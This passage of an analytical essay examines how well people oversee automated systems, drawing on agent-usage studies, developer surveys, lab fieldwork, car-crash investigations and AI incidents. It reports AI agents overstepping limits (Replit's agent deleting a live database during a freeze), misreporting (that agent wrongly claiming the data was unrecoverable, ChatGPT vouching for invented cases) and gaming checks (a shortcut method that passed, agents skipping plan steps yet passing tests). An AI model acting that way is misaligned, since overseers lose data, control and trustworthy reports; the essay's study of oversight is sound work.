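The same numbers could also reflect complacency. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* observes that experienced users don't intervene much more often and still let 91% of turns run uninterrupted. Some of the increase may come from objections that a beginner would have made by refusing a prompt. Not every interruption means that someone caught an error, either. In a sample of 500,000, users interrupted to correct the agent or supply missing technical context 32% of the time, because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time, and because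 they already had enough help to continue alone 7% of the time.

Experienced users also differ from beginners in other ways. The study followed people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such people may have trusted the agent more from the start. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the product's settings at the time steered beginners towards approving every action.

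Two other results in the study complicate Anthropic's interpretation. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent may have needed less correction because it had improved. Among business customers, a person was involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Approving each step is less practical when there are many steps, but people may also be supervising least where mistakes are hardest to spot. Both percentages are upper limits, because the model that classified the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

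*SWE-chat*, a Stanford study (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), uses records that don't depend on an AI company. It gathered almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In Claude Code sessions, these developers interrupted the agent in about 4.5% of turns, but they pushed back far more often after it had finished. About 46% of their prompts corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. A study that counted only interruptions would therefore miss most of their supervision.

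The developers pushed back about as often when the agent wrote virtually all the code as when they wrote some of it themselves. But when the agent wrote virtually all of it, the code introduced 0.47 security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents shared the writing and 0.12 when people wrote everything. Someone can repeatedly correct how a program looks without noticing that it exposes a password. An automated scanner counted the weaknesses, and people may use agents differently for programs that tend to have them. The developers had also chosen to make their work public, which may have made them more careful than most.

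### Records that could separate skill from complacency

As users gain experience, the share of an agent's errors they catch should hold steady or rise if they are supervising better, and fall if they are growing complacent. Neither Anthropic nor Baumann and colleagues report this share. A company could measure it by planting harmless errors at random in the work agents do for new and experienced users, then following the same people for months. It would have to compare tasks of similar difficulty and count the good work people rejected as well as the errors they caught.

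*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes something similar for agents that need human approval. A firm would record how long each approval takes and how often reviewers edit or reject a proposal. It would also show reviewers proposals with important errors, and intercept those proposals before they took effect.

Review time is informative only alongside such tests, because a reviewer who takes ten seconds instead of a minute may have stopped reading or may have learned where the errors usually are. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, who recommend several of the same measures in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, warn that collecting this data amounts to workplace surveillance and that people adjust to whatever an employer measures. Staff who know that quick approvals look bad can wait before clicking, much as Tesla drivers learned to nudge the wheel.

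### What developers say they check

Surveys can cover what people read, which logs don't capture, but the answers depend heavily on the question. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) asked about seven kinds of action, such as opening files that contain passwords or running destructive commands. Salerno and colleagues asked how people deal with permission requests in general. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) asked about reading code before running it.

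| Survey | Respondents | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 203 developers who use coding agents | How often they approve each kind of action without close review | 64% often do so for at least one kind |
| Salerno and colleagues | 107 software practitioners | How they handle permission requests | 48% read them carefully, 34% skim, 21% approve by default |
| *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* | 116 people | Whether they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it | 25% do |

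The 64% may be less worrying than it sounds, because some of the seven kinds of action, such as using the internet, are often harmless. But 21% of the developers often approved access to passwords and other sensitive files without close review. Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were not clearly more careful about approving its actions. Of this group, 61% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Someone who reads only the finished code will not see that the agent opened a password file while writing it.

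Distrust didn't reliably lead to checking either. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 63% of respondents doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, yet a third said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee said careful approval "defeats the point of being faster" because there was something to click every ten seconds.

Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, so it is probably not just because heavy users hear of more problems and approve more requests. Developers who readily report problems may also be more willing to admit their own shortcuts. Developers who worked on systems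 whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm also reported more approvals without close review, for six of the seven kinds of action.

In 110 comparisons, Wu and colleagues never found that developers who gave agents more freedom used more safeguards, such as restricting what the agent can reach. More freedom often went with less careful approval. This suggests that experienced users haven't found a better way to supervise, since we might expect them to add safeguards as they give agents more freedom. But a developer might watch an agent closely without using any formal safeguard, and 57% of the respondents said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed.

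People may also overstate how much they check. Pilots in simulators have remembered seeing warning signs that were never there, and 73% of the respondents to Salerno and colleagues said they fully understood what their agents were doing. The researchers recruited mainly through professional networks, social media and, for some of Wu and colleagues' respondents, a paid survey site, so the percentages don't represent developers in general, and they are even less representative of people outside software. Programmers who don't read the code can at least run it, as 73% of the respondents in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* did to check it, but a family can't test an aquarium total that way.

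### Fruit flies and three kinds of oversight

Fieldwork can show in more detail than a survey what checking an agent's work involves. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a report for the research institute Data & Society, describes a computational biology laboratory whose scientists test agents on ordinary research tasks. It divides oversight into steering the agent beforehand with instructions and limits, monitoring it during the run, and auditing its work afterwards.

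In one task that shows why auditing is hard, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly with plenty of data to represent all the others. That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The scientists found the problem only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

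Reviewing an agent's steps can take more time than the task justifies. Passi and Singh cite a study in which a team of five agents worked out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log was 7,230 words long.

Monitoring an agent requires knowing which signs matter. In another task, the agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher, whom the report calls Ryo, first looked at a graph of the left and right legs. These legs alternate when a fly walks, so two lines rising together would mean something had already gone wrong. This check takes seconds, but it misses a subtler error. The programming language Python numbers items from zero, while MATLAB numbers them from one. An agent that moves data between the two without adjusting the numbering shifts every label by one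 video frame, and the graph still looks right.

The scientists found it hard to decide how much to tell the agent when steering it. With only a goal and the data, it had to invent a method, and it did slightly worse. Detailed instructions left less room for mistakes, but writing them meant doing much of the scientific thinking in advance. The scientists worried that an agent with such instructions would only be assembling their solution. The longer instructions also made the agent more expensive to run, which Ryo had not expected.

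These scientists worked in one laboratory, and they were building tests for agents, not relying on them for their own research. They ran the agents under set conditions and examined the results later. The leg example therefore shows what a useful warning sign looks like, but not whether a busy scientist would notice it during a run. A few cases also cannot show how often agents take such shortcuts, though the single fly is enough to prove that a correct number can come from an unacceptable method.

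Developers also take shortcuts when checking an agent's work. In interviews for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), several treated an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done and checked the plan instead of the code. Others relied on automated tests or glanced at samples of the output. These shortcuts are sensible when the plan matches the work and the tests cover what matters. But the developers who tried Waypoint found that an agent can leave out part of an approved plan and still pass every test.

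### Whether agents wear down their overseers

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that the way companies design agents makes such shortcuts almost inevitable. Their position paper, from August 2026, says that "oversight degrades the overseer". (Passi also co-wrote the laboratory report, so the two are not independent.)

The argument is that someone who delegates a task must pursue their own goal while also judging the agent's plans, tools and actions, which appear faster than anyone can read them. Interfaces display what the software can easily show, which may not be what a person needs to spot a mistake. Users respond by approving more and examining less. Their skills also fade for lack of practice, as Bainbridge argued about factory operators.

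Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi describe a possible feedback loop that had no equivalent in Bainbridge's factories. Developers often train and evaluate models using people's reactions. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and developers count those approvals as success, future models may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would give users even less reason to look closely. This could happen without anybody intending it. The paper doesn't show it happening in a deployed agent.

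Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi respond to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They argue that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions while its plan is still changing. This difference makes adaptation harder but not impossible, and the rise in interruptions among experienced Claude Code users could be an early sign that people are adapting. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also concede that better tools would help, but argue that no display can make up for a reviewer who is exhausted or lacks the knowledge to judge the work.

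The slogan covers two kinds of decline, loss of attention and loss of skill, which need different evidence. Good evidence for loss of attention comes from vigilance experiments and from Anthropic's testers, who blocked fewer dangerous commands late in a session. But attention can recover, as it did when Mackworth gave volunteers a half-hour break. A loss of skill would be more serious, because a rested reviewer would still not know enough to see what was wrong.

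### Evidence on lost skills

The most direct evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced an AI system for spotting growths in the bowel. It compared only examinations done without AI, in the three months before the system arrived and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

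That is a large drop for doctors with years of practice, but patients were not randomly assigned to examinations with or without AI. The patients examined without it may have differed from those seen before, or the doctors' workload may have changed. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill. The doctors may have come to expect a prompt and searched less thoroughly without one, and that habit would be easier to reverse than a lost skill.

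Other research often doesn't measure the loss of skills. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reviews evidence that heavier users of AI do less critical thinking, but points out that surveys taken at a single time can't establish that anyone's skills have declined. People who dislike a kind of thinking may use AI more to avoid it. The paper also cites a synthesis by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, in which several studies found that people did better while they had access to generative AI but no better, and sometimes worse, once they lost it. Some of those people may never have learned the skill, which is a different problem from a professional forgetting it.

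Losing knowledge would matter for people who direct agents. Among Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, Anthropic found clear evidence of eventual success in 15% of those with expert users and 4% of those with novices, after adjusting for the kind of task. But the model that rated users' expertise based its ratings partly on what they asked the agent to verify and whether they corrected it. Some of the gap may therefore exist because people who check more succeed more, regardless of how much they know.

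The Polish doctors still did the examinations themselves while AI pointed out possible growths. Someone who hands over a whole task gets less practice, so their skills could fade faster. But the study measured how well doctors found growths without AI, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes, which is the skill an overseer needs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend that people regularly do the underlying work without AI. An employer could score those sessions, and occasionally plant errors in the agent's work, to find out whether either skill was declining.

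## Investigations of car crashes and of agent failures

After a serious failure, investigators can obtain evidence that researchers rarely see, such as the last seconds of data from a car's driver-facing camera or a lawyer's explanation to a judge of why nobody looked up a case. They use it to work out what the person in charge could have noticed and when.

### The Autopilot inquiry

In April 2024 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed its inquiry into Tesla's Autopilot. Its report, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), covers 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. NHTSA set aside 489 of them, for example because another vehicle was at fault or there was too little data to judge. In 211 of the other 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. In 145, the car left a slippery road. In the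 remaining 111, it left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. Some of those drivers may have been watching the road but believed that the car was still steering.

NHTSA blamed a mismatch in Autopilot's design. The system was easy to switch on and took over much of the steering, which made drivers confident in it, but its checks on whether they were watching were weak. A car that steers smoothly for an hour needs a much better check than one that wanders around its lane, because its driver has no steering errors to correct and so no reason to look up.

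Tesla told drivers to stay attentive while using Autopilot, but NHTSA found that "foreseeable" misuse of the system had played an apparent role in at least 13 fatal crashes. Manufacturers can design against misuse they can predict. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings, and conceded in its filing that the existing controls might not be enough to prevent misuse.

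### Tesla inquiries since 2024

On the day it closed the inquiry, NHTSA opened another into whether the recall had worked. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists 20 crashes in cars that already had the new software. Owners had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily turn it off again. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), Tesla had updated almost 99% of the recalled cars by the end of 2025, but that figure shows only that the cars received the software.

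Later investigations have mostly been about Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable Level 2 system that also changes lanes and responds to traffic lights. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) opened an investigation of about 2.9 million cars. By March 2026, Electrek had counted 58 incidents in the investigation, such as cars running red lights and crossing into opposing lanes.

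A second investigation concerns how FSD responds when glare or dust in the air blocks its cameras' view. The software should detect the problem and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) describes nine crashes, one of them fatal, in which the warning came too late or not at all. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Drivers who assumed the cameras were working because they got no warning were making an error of omission, like the students who missed events when their computer aid did not alert them. Tesla told NHTSA that a later update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

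Tesla's messages have also caused concern. NHTSA wrote to the company that one feature might encourage drowsy drivers to switch FSD on, although they are the least able to supervise it. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a member of Congress asked the government to act on misuse of Tesla's systems, citing 43 videos that appeared to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas.

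Some inquiries have had little to do with drivers' attention. *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that NHTSA closed a case about a feature for moving a parked car by phone, after finding about 100 minor crashes and no injuries. *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (Lambert, 2026) describes a petition about Tesla's robotaxis that the agency was reviewing in October 2026.

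### Two crashes with Ford's BlueCruise

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes in more depth than NHTSA usually does, but it can only recommend changes. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary vehicle at over 70 mph at night without the driver or the car braking.

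In San Antonio, Texas, the driver was following directions to a charging station on the car's central screen. BlueCruise tracked the driver's gaze with a camera and gave an alert after five seconds of looking away from the road, but any glance back of at least 0.2 seconds restarted the count. In the last five seconds before the crash, the driver looked at the screen for 1.4 seconds, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.6, the road for 0.4, the screen for 1.0 and the road for 0.2. The software recorded the driver as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

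The driver had also received two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after looking away for at least five seconds. The NTSB calculated from these alerts that the driver had spent 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds looking away. The driver later told Ford that they had definitely been paying attention to the road. They may have believed this, since pilots in simulators also misremembered what they had checked. Moments before the crash, the driver of an ordinary car had seen the same stationary vehicle and changed lanes to avoid it.

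BlueCruise also had a limit that its driver could hardly have discovered by watching it. Ford had designed its cruise control not to slow down at speeds above 65 mph for vehicles that the sensors had never detected moving, because signs and bridges might otherwise trigger sudden braking. The owner's manual didn't specifically mention this. Someone who had seen the car slow for moving traffic hundreds of times would reasonably expect it to slow for a stopped car too. Emergency braking, a separate system, could respond to stationary vehicles, but Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect the system to do so in conditions like these.

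The second crash, in Philadelphia, had more causes. The driver was impaired by alcohol and possibly cannabis, and was doing 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. The software recorded with high confidence that the driver was looking at the road throughout the last five seconds before impact. But a photograph from the same camera, taken two seconds before impact, shows a dark object in the driver's hand near the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position with a phone, and the software classified looking at the phone as looking through the windscreen.

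The NTSB gave the probable cause of each crash as the driver's failure to respond, with distraction from overreliance on the automation and, in Philadelphia, impairment. In San Antonio, the car's inability to detect the stationary vehicle contributed to the crash. In Philadelphia, the contributing factors were speeding and Ford's failure to prevent it. The NTSB recommended that Ford's system add up short glances over a longer period and detect whether a driver is looking at the road or at a phone held in the same line of sight.

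Ford replied that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise" and that alcohol was a key factor in "these incidents", according to CarPro. The first point is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, because the timer worked as Ford had designed it. The second is misleading about the San Antonio crash, where the NTSB ruled out intoxication in the Ford driver and the impaired person was in the stationary car. In the version Shepardson reported for Reuters, Ford described only one of the two Ford drivers as impaired. The NTSB also concluded that both crashes would still have happened with an updated BlueCruise, according to CBT News.

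### A paid observer in Tempe

People sometimes argue that trained staff would watch more reliably than ordinary drivers. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a driverless car and paid an operator to sit behind the wheel and take over when necessary.

The NTSB's 2019 report on the crash found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle, and each change disrupted its prediction of where she was going. The operator could not see any of this. The operator, who had been distracted by a personal phone throughout the trip, looked up about a second before impact. The car sounded an alert about 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to react.

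An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or at least slow down, but Uber had done little to make sure its operators watched the road. Several months earlier, it had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the recordings. Reviewing a few random trips would very likely have exposed a habit of not watching the road before anyone was killed.

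### A database deleted during a freeze

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that sells tools for writing and running programs. Lemkin had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies. Lemkin published screenshots of the exchange, and Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and apologised.

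Lemkin was following the project closely and posting about it almost daily, but saw the deletion only after it had happened. The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and the software did not enforce it. The agent then reported that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and got it back, so the agent's report was easy to disprove in this case, but only for someone willing to doubt it.

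A permission prompt for the deletion might have helped, although Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Replit began separating the database that the agent works on from the one that customers use. This is more dependable because it doesn't require a user to notice the dangerous command in time.

### Invented cases and references

Lawyers have been citing invented cases in court filings since at least 2023, when *Mata v. Avianca* made the problem famous. A New York lawyer had used ChatGPT, then only a chatbot, to research a passenger's injury claim against an airline. The resulting filing cited six decisions that did not exist, and a second lawyer at the firm signed it without reading any of them.

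The draft contained the cases' names and reference numbers, so as soon as they had it, either lawyer could have exposed the fault in minutes by looking up a single case in a legal database. The first lawyer instead asked ChatGPT, the source of the error, whether one of the cases was real, and it answered that it was. The airline's lawyers, who had a reason to look for weaknesses, could not find the cases and told the court.

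In 2025, the consulting firm Deloitte delivered a report on the welfare system to the Australian government under a contract worth about A$440,000. After the government published it, Christopher Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a colleague with a book the colleague had never written. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version, in which it disclosed that it had used a language model, and repaid part of its fee.

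The officials who accepted the report saw a long list of plausible references from a reputable firm. Rudge recognised one as false because he knew the field, but a clerk could also have found it by checking a library catalogue. Invented references are among the easiest faults to catch, yet these passed through two organisations that could have caught them, perhaps because each assumed that somebody else had checked.

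### A code change that a reviewer stopped

Review can also work. In a 2026 incident report, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, described how a human reviewer stopped an unauthorized code change.

Code review has some advantages over the other kinds of oversight in these cases, because a reviewer normally sees the exact changes before they take effect and can reject them without having to undo anything. Lemkin had no such opportunity, and the driver in San Antonio had only a few seconds. The code review case shows that a person can catch an agent exceeding its instructions, but not how often reviewers do. A reviewer facing a thousand changes a day might have approved the same one.

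### Who is held responsible

In 2019, prosecutors announced that they saw no basis for charging Uber over Herzberg's death. They later charged only the car's operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human often takes the blame, even if that person had little control over what happened. Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In the same way, the person who takes the blame protects the technology and its makers. This can suit a company, which can present the human in the loop as a safeguard before an accident and blame them afterwards.

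The Ford investigation offers some support for this. The NTSB found serious flaws in how the camera judged attention, but its statements of probable cause mention the drivers' distraction and leave out the camera. Someone who read only those statements would not learn that the car had recorded both drivers as watching the road.

Other cases fit less well. In August 2025, a Florida jury held Tesla 33% responsible and the driver 67% responsible for a crash that killed a woman at the roadside. The driver had been using Autopilot and had reached for a dropped phone. The jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million. The Autopilot recall also made Tesla responsible for fixing the problem. After the deletion, Replit took the blame and apologized to Lemkin, the human in charge.

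The lawyers in *Mata* are a poor example of a crumple zone, too. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000, mainly because they had stood by the cases after the cases were questioned. They had the time, skill and means to check. Blaming someone for missing a fault that the system hid, or for failing to stay alert through uneventful hours, is much less reasonable. The Tempe crash falls between these extremes, because the operator chose to look at a phone but Uber could predict that some operators would.

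### What Article 14 asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is the best-known law on human oversight of AI. It applies to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help police and border officials. A coding agent or a family's shopping agent would not usually count as high-risk.

Article 14 makes the companies that supply AI systems mainly responsible for enabling overseers to stay alert to automation bias, their own tendency to rely on a system too much. The World Economic Forum's opinion article *The oversight paradox* describes this as a duty of the overseers themselves. Suppliers must also design a system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Another article of the law requires organisations that use such systems to choose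 overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Knowing about a bias only partly protects people from it, as Skitka's students showed after their lesson on automation bias. The World Economic Forum article similarly objects that a law can guarantee people the chance to intervene but not the ability to tell when they should. It proposes that overseers demonstrate they can override the system, an ability a regulator could at least test.

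The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties for most high-risk systems. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The European Parliament and the member states' governments backed those dates in the spring of 2026. An employer that screens applicants with AI therefore probably has until December 2027 to comply, and nobody yet knows how Article 14 will work in practice.

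### Green's case against oversight policies

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reviews 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Some ban fully automated decisions, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others require "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all of them depend on oversight that people mostly can't provide. In experiments, officials and volunteers followed bad advice from algorithms, rejected good advice and failed to tell the two apart.

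Green also argues that the policies do harm even when everyone follows them. A promise of human review makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, and it moves responsibility from the people who chose the algorithm to the clerk who uses it. Green would reverse the burden of proof, so that an agency would have to show that using the algorithm is justified at all and produce evidence that people can oversee it as proposed. The public or its representatives would then have to approve.

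In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point out that besides catching errors, a person may be involved to explain a decision, treat the person affected with respect, slow the process down or take responsibility. A benefits officer who rarely overrules the computer may still help a claimant who needs someone to listen. Their point answers part of Green's case, but it does little to help a principal find out whether an agent's work is right.

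Another reply is to design oversight on the assumption that overseers are fallible. *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (Laux, 2023) proposes rules that assume overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, including oversight of the overseers. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) lists what an effective overseer needs, which is the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own behaviour and suitable intentions. Uber's operator could have braked but lacked the self-control. Lemkin lacked the power to stop the deletion, though he fully intended to protect the data.

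These replies explain how oversight could work, whereas Green asks for evidence that it does work in a particular case. Tests can provide such evidence, as when Anthropic plants commands or airports insert images of weapons into X-ray scans to measure what reviewers catch. But Green's own evidence comes mostly from algorithms that give advice, such as predictions of whether a defendant will reoffend. An official who receives such a prediction still takes the final step, while people overseeing agents often don't.

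### Why case reports give no rates

Investigators choose cases because something went wrong, so their files leave out every failure that somebody caught in time. Suppose agents at one company attempt 100 harmful actions and its reviewers stop 90, while agents at another attempt ten and its reviewers stop none. Each company has ten incidents, and human review failed in all of them. An investigator who saw only the incidents could not tell which company had the better reviewers.

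Failures that nobody noticed are missing too. Crashes are hard to overlook, but it is easy to miss that automation was involved. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month after it happened, when the NTSB called. The NTSB concluded that the federal database of crashes involving Level 2 systems is probably incomplete. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and in January 2026 it still had 8,313 records to read by hand in its search for traffic violations by FSD (NHTSA, 2026).

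To calculate a rate, investigators also need to know how often people used the system without trouble. The 211 crashes are 45% of the 467 NHTSA analysed, but that share doesn't show how likely a driver using Autopilot is to have such a crash, or whether the same drivers would have had fewer without it. Companies hold most of the mileage data and choose what to publish. In a June 2026 letter, Senator Markey's office (2026) accused Tesla of promoting FSD with misleading and incomplete safety statistics, and urged NHTSA to close the gaps in the data it collects.

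There is even less to count for AI agents. A deleted database or an invented court case becomes public because someone is harmed and complains, but an error that nobody discovers, such as a wrong aquarium total, goes unreported.

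## How far the comparison with self-driving cars holds

Researchers have filmed drivers for weeks as they supervised automation in everyday life. There seems to be no comparable footage of people supervising AI agents, so writers on AI often reason from cars. The Irish Times column *The very human problem with not-quite-self-driving cars* warns that the problem with Level 2 driving systems matters to everyone from coders to doctors, because other industries are adopting automated "co-pilots". IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks* draws five conclusions about AI from an automation expert's work at the US highway safety agency.

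Others think the comparison can mislead. Gies Business (2026), part of the University of Illinois, calls it "imperfect but instructive" because driving demands near-total reliability and most office work doesn't. A blog post, *AI Code Is Self-Driving?* (2026), points out that programmers can undo a mistake by restoring an earlier version of their code, which isn't possible in driving.

| | Driver using a Level 2 system | User of an AI agent |
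|---|---|---|
| Time to react | Seconds | Often hours, but none if the agent acts without asking |
| Can the system stop and wait? | Not safely in moving traffic | Yes |
| Can anyone undo the action? | No | Sometimes |
| Is a failure visible? | A crash is obvious at once | Often not |
| How many systems does one person watch? | One | One to several dozen |
| What does the person see? | The road itself | Mostly the agent's own account |

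### Where agents are easier to oversee

The user of an agent has far more time to respond than a driver who must take over from a self-driving car. *Why we’re aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015), from the Google project that became the driverless taxi company Waymo, cites research in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely, and a government study in which some took up to 17 seconds. An agent that stops at a permission prompt can wait for hours until the user answers, and someone reviewing a finished report can pause to look up a price.

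But extra time helps only if people use it. Users hurry through permission prompts, and the people who had five minutes to judge each of an agent's answers still accepted nearly half of the wrong ones. An agent that acts without asking gives its user no time to check the action first, as Lemkin found when Replit's agent deleted the database.

Users can also rerun a task from the same starting point, which no driver can do with a stretch of traffic. If two runs of the aquarium errand give different totals, at least one is wrong. Matching totals are weaker evidence of accuracy, because both runs may have made the same guess about the child's price.

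Undoing an agent's action is sometimes difficult or impossible. *The Undo Button Your Agent Assumes Exists* (2026) argues that whether an action can be undone depends on the system it affects, not on the action itself. A deleted customer record can be restored if the database keeps deleted records for a month, but is otherwise lost, and an agent can't tell from the command which will happen. Some actions can't be undone on any system. *Remediation*, an essay on recovering from agents' mistakes, gives the example of an email that the wrong person has already read. *AI Code Is Self-Driving?* warns that even in programming, reversing an old decision can take more work than rewriting the code from scratch.

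### Where driving is easier to oversee

Everyone involved in a car crash knows about it immediately, but a family that buys the wrong aquarium passes may never find out. Drivers also learn from small mistakes, such as a car drifting in its lane, but the family learns almost nothing about its agent from reports it hasn't checked.

Drivers can also check the road through the windscreen without relying on the car's sensors, whereas an agent's user mostly reads an account written by the system that may have made the mistake.

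Drivers sometimes see a danger and still don't act. Mikael Ljung Aust, who studies driver behaviour at Volvo, tested employees on a track with alerts that kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. According to The Irish Times, almost 30% still let the car drive into an object. They said they had seen it but trusted the car to deal with it until it was too late. Volvo's employees may trust its cars more than most people do. But because these drivers were watching, their failure was automation bias, not complacency, and a better view would not have prevented it.

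The biggest practical difference is the number of systems one person supervises. Sumner supervised about 64 copies of Claude at once. Someone who divided an hour equally between 64 agents would give each less than a minute. Drivers watch only one car, so studies of them probably understate how little attention a person can give each agent.

Gies Business is right that most office mistakes do less damage than a crash, so it often makes sense to accept some errors and check less. But that argument is based on the damage a typical error does, so it gives little reassurance to a company whose agent occasionally deletes live data, or whose staff can't tell which figures are wrong.

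### Keeping the driver and monitoring attention

Most carmakers have kept the driver responsible and added sensors or cameras to check that the driver is watching. Drivers adapted to the reminders during the month with Autopilot, and the Volvo test suggests that some people trust the automation too much even when they are paying attention. Aust and several other safety experts would have the driver keep steering, with the automation guiding them in the background when necessary.

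The equivalent for agents would be a person writing the report while the AI points out possible mistakes. That gives up much of the time saved by delegating. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2026) argues that a tool can't automate a task and collaborate on it at the same time, so designers have to choose. A tool that attempts full automation and falls short also makes a poor collaborator, because it gets in the way of the expertise people need to correct its failures.

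An employer who keeps human reviewers can measure them more directly than a carmaker can measure drivers. The employer can put a false figure in an agent's report, see whether the reviewer catches it, and remove it before anyone acts on it. A carmaker can use a camera to record where a driver looks, but nobody could safely put a real hazard in front of a commuter to test their response.

Planting errors to measure how many a reviewer catches takes a lot of work. If the reviewer catches about half, estimating that rate to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 planted errors. If one task in fifty contains a planted error, the reviewer would have to check 5,000 tasks. Planting errors more often would be faster, but people look harder when errors are common, so the result would overstate the share they usually catch. A family can't measure this unless the agent's provider does it for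 them.

### Why Google gave up supervised driving

Google tried keeping a human driver as a backup before it decided to do without one. According to Waymo, in autumn 2012 employees from outside the project volunteered to use its Lexus cars for the freeway part of their commute. They merged onto the freeway themselves, settled into a lane and switched on the self-driving feature. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and they had to be ready to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to pay attention, and they knew they were on camera.

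The volunteers liked the cars, and one reported having the energy to exercise and cook dinner after work. But they had promised to watch the road and didn't. One turned around at 65 mph to search the back seat for a laptop to charge a phone. The developers considered ways to keep drivers engaged, then decided to build cars that needed no human intervention, partly because of this inattention and partly to serve people who can't drive.

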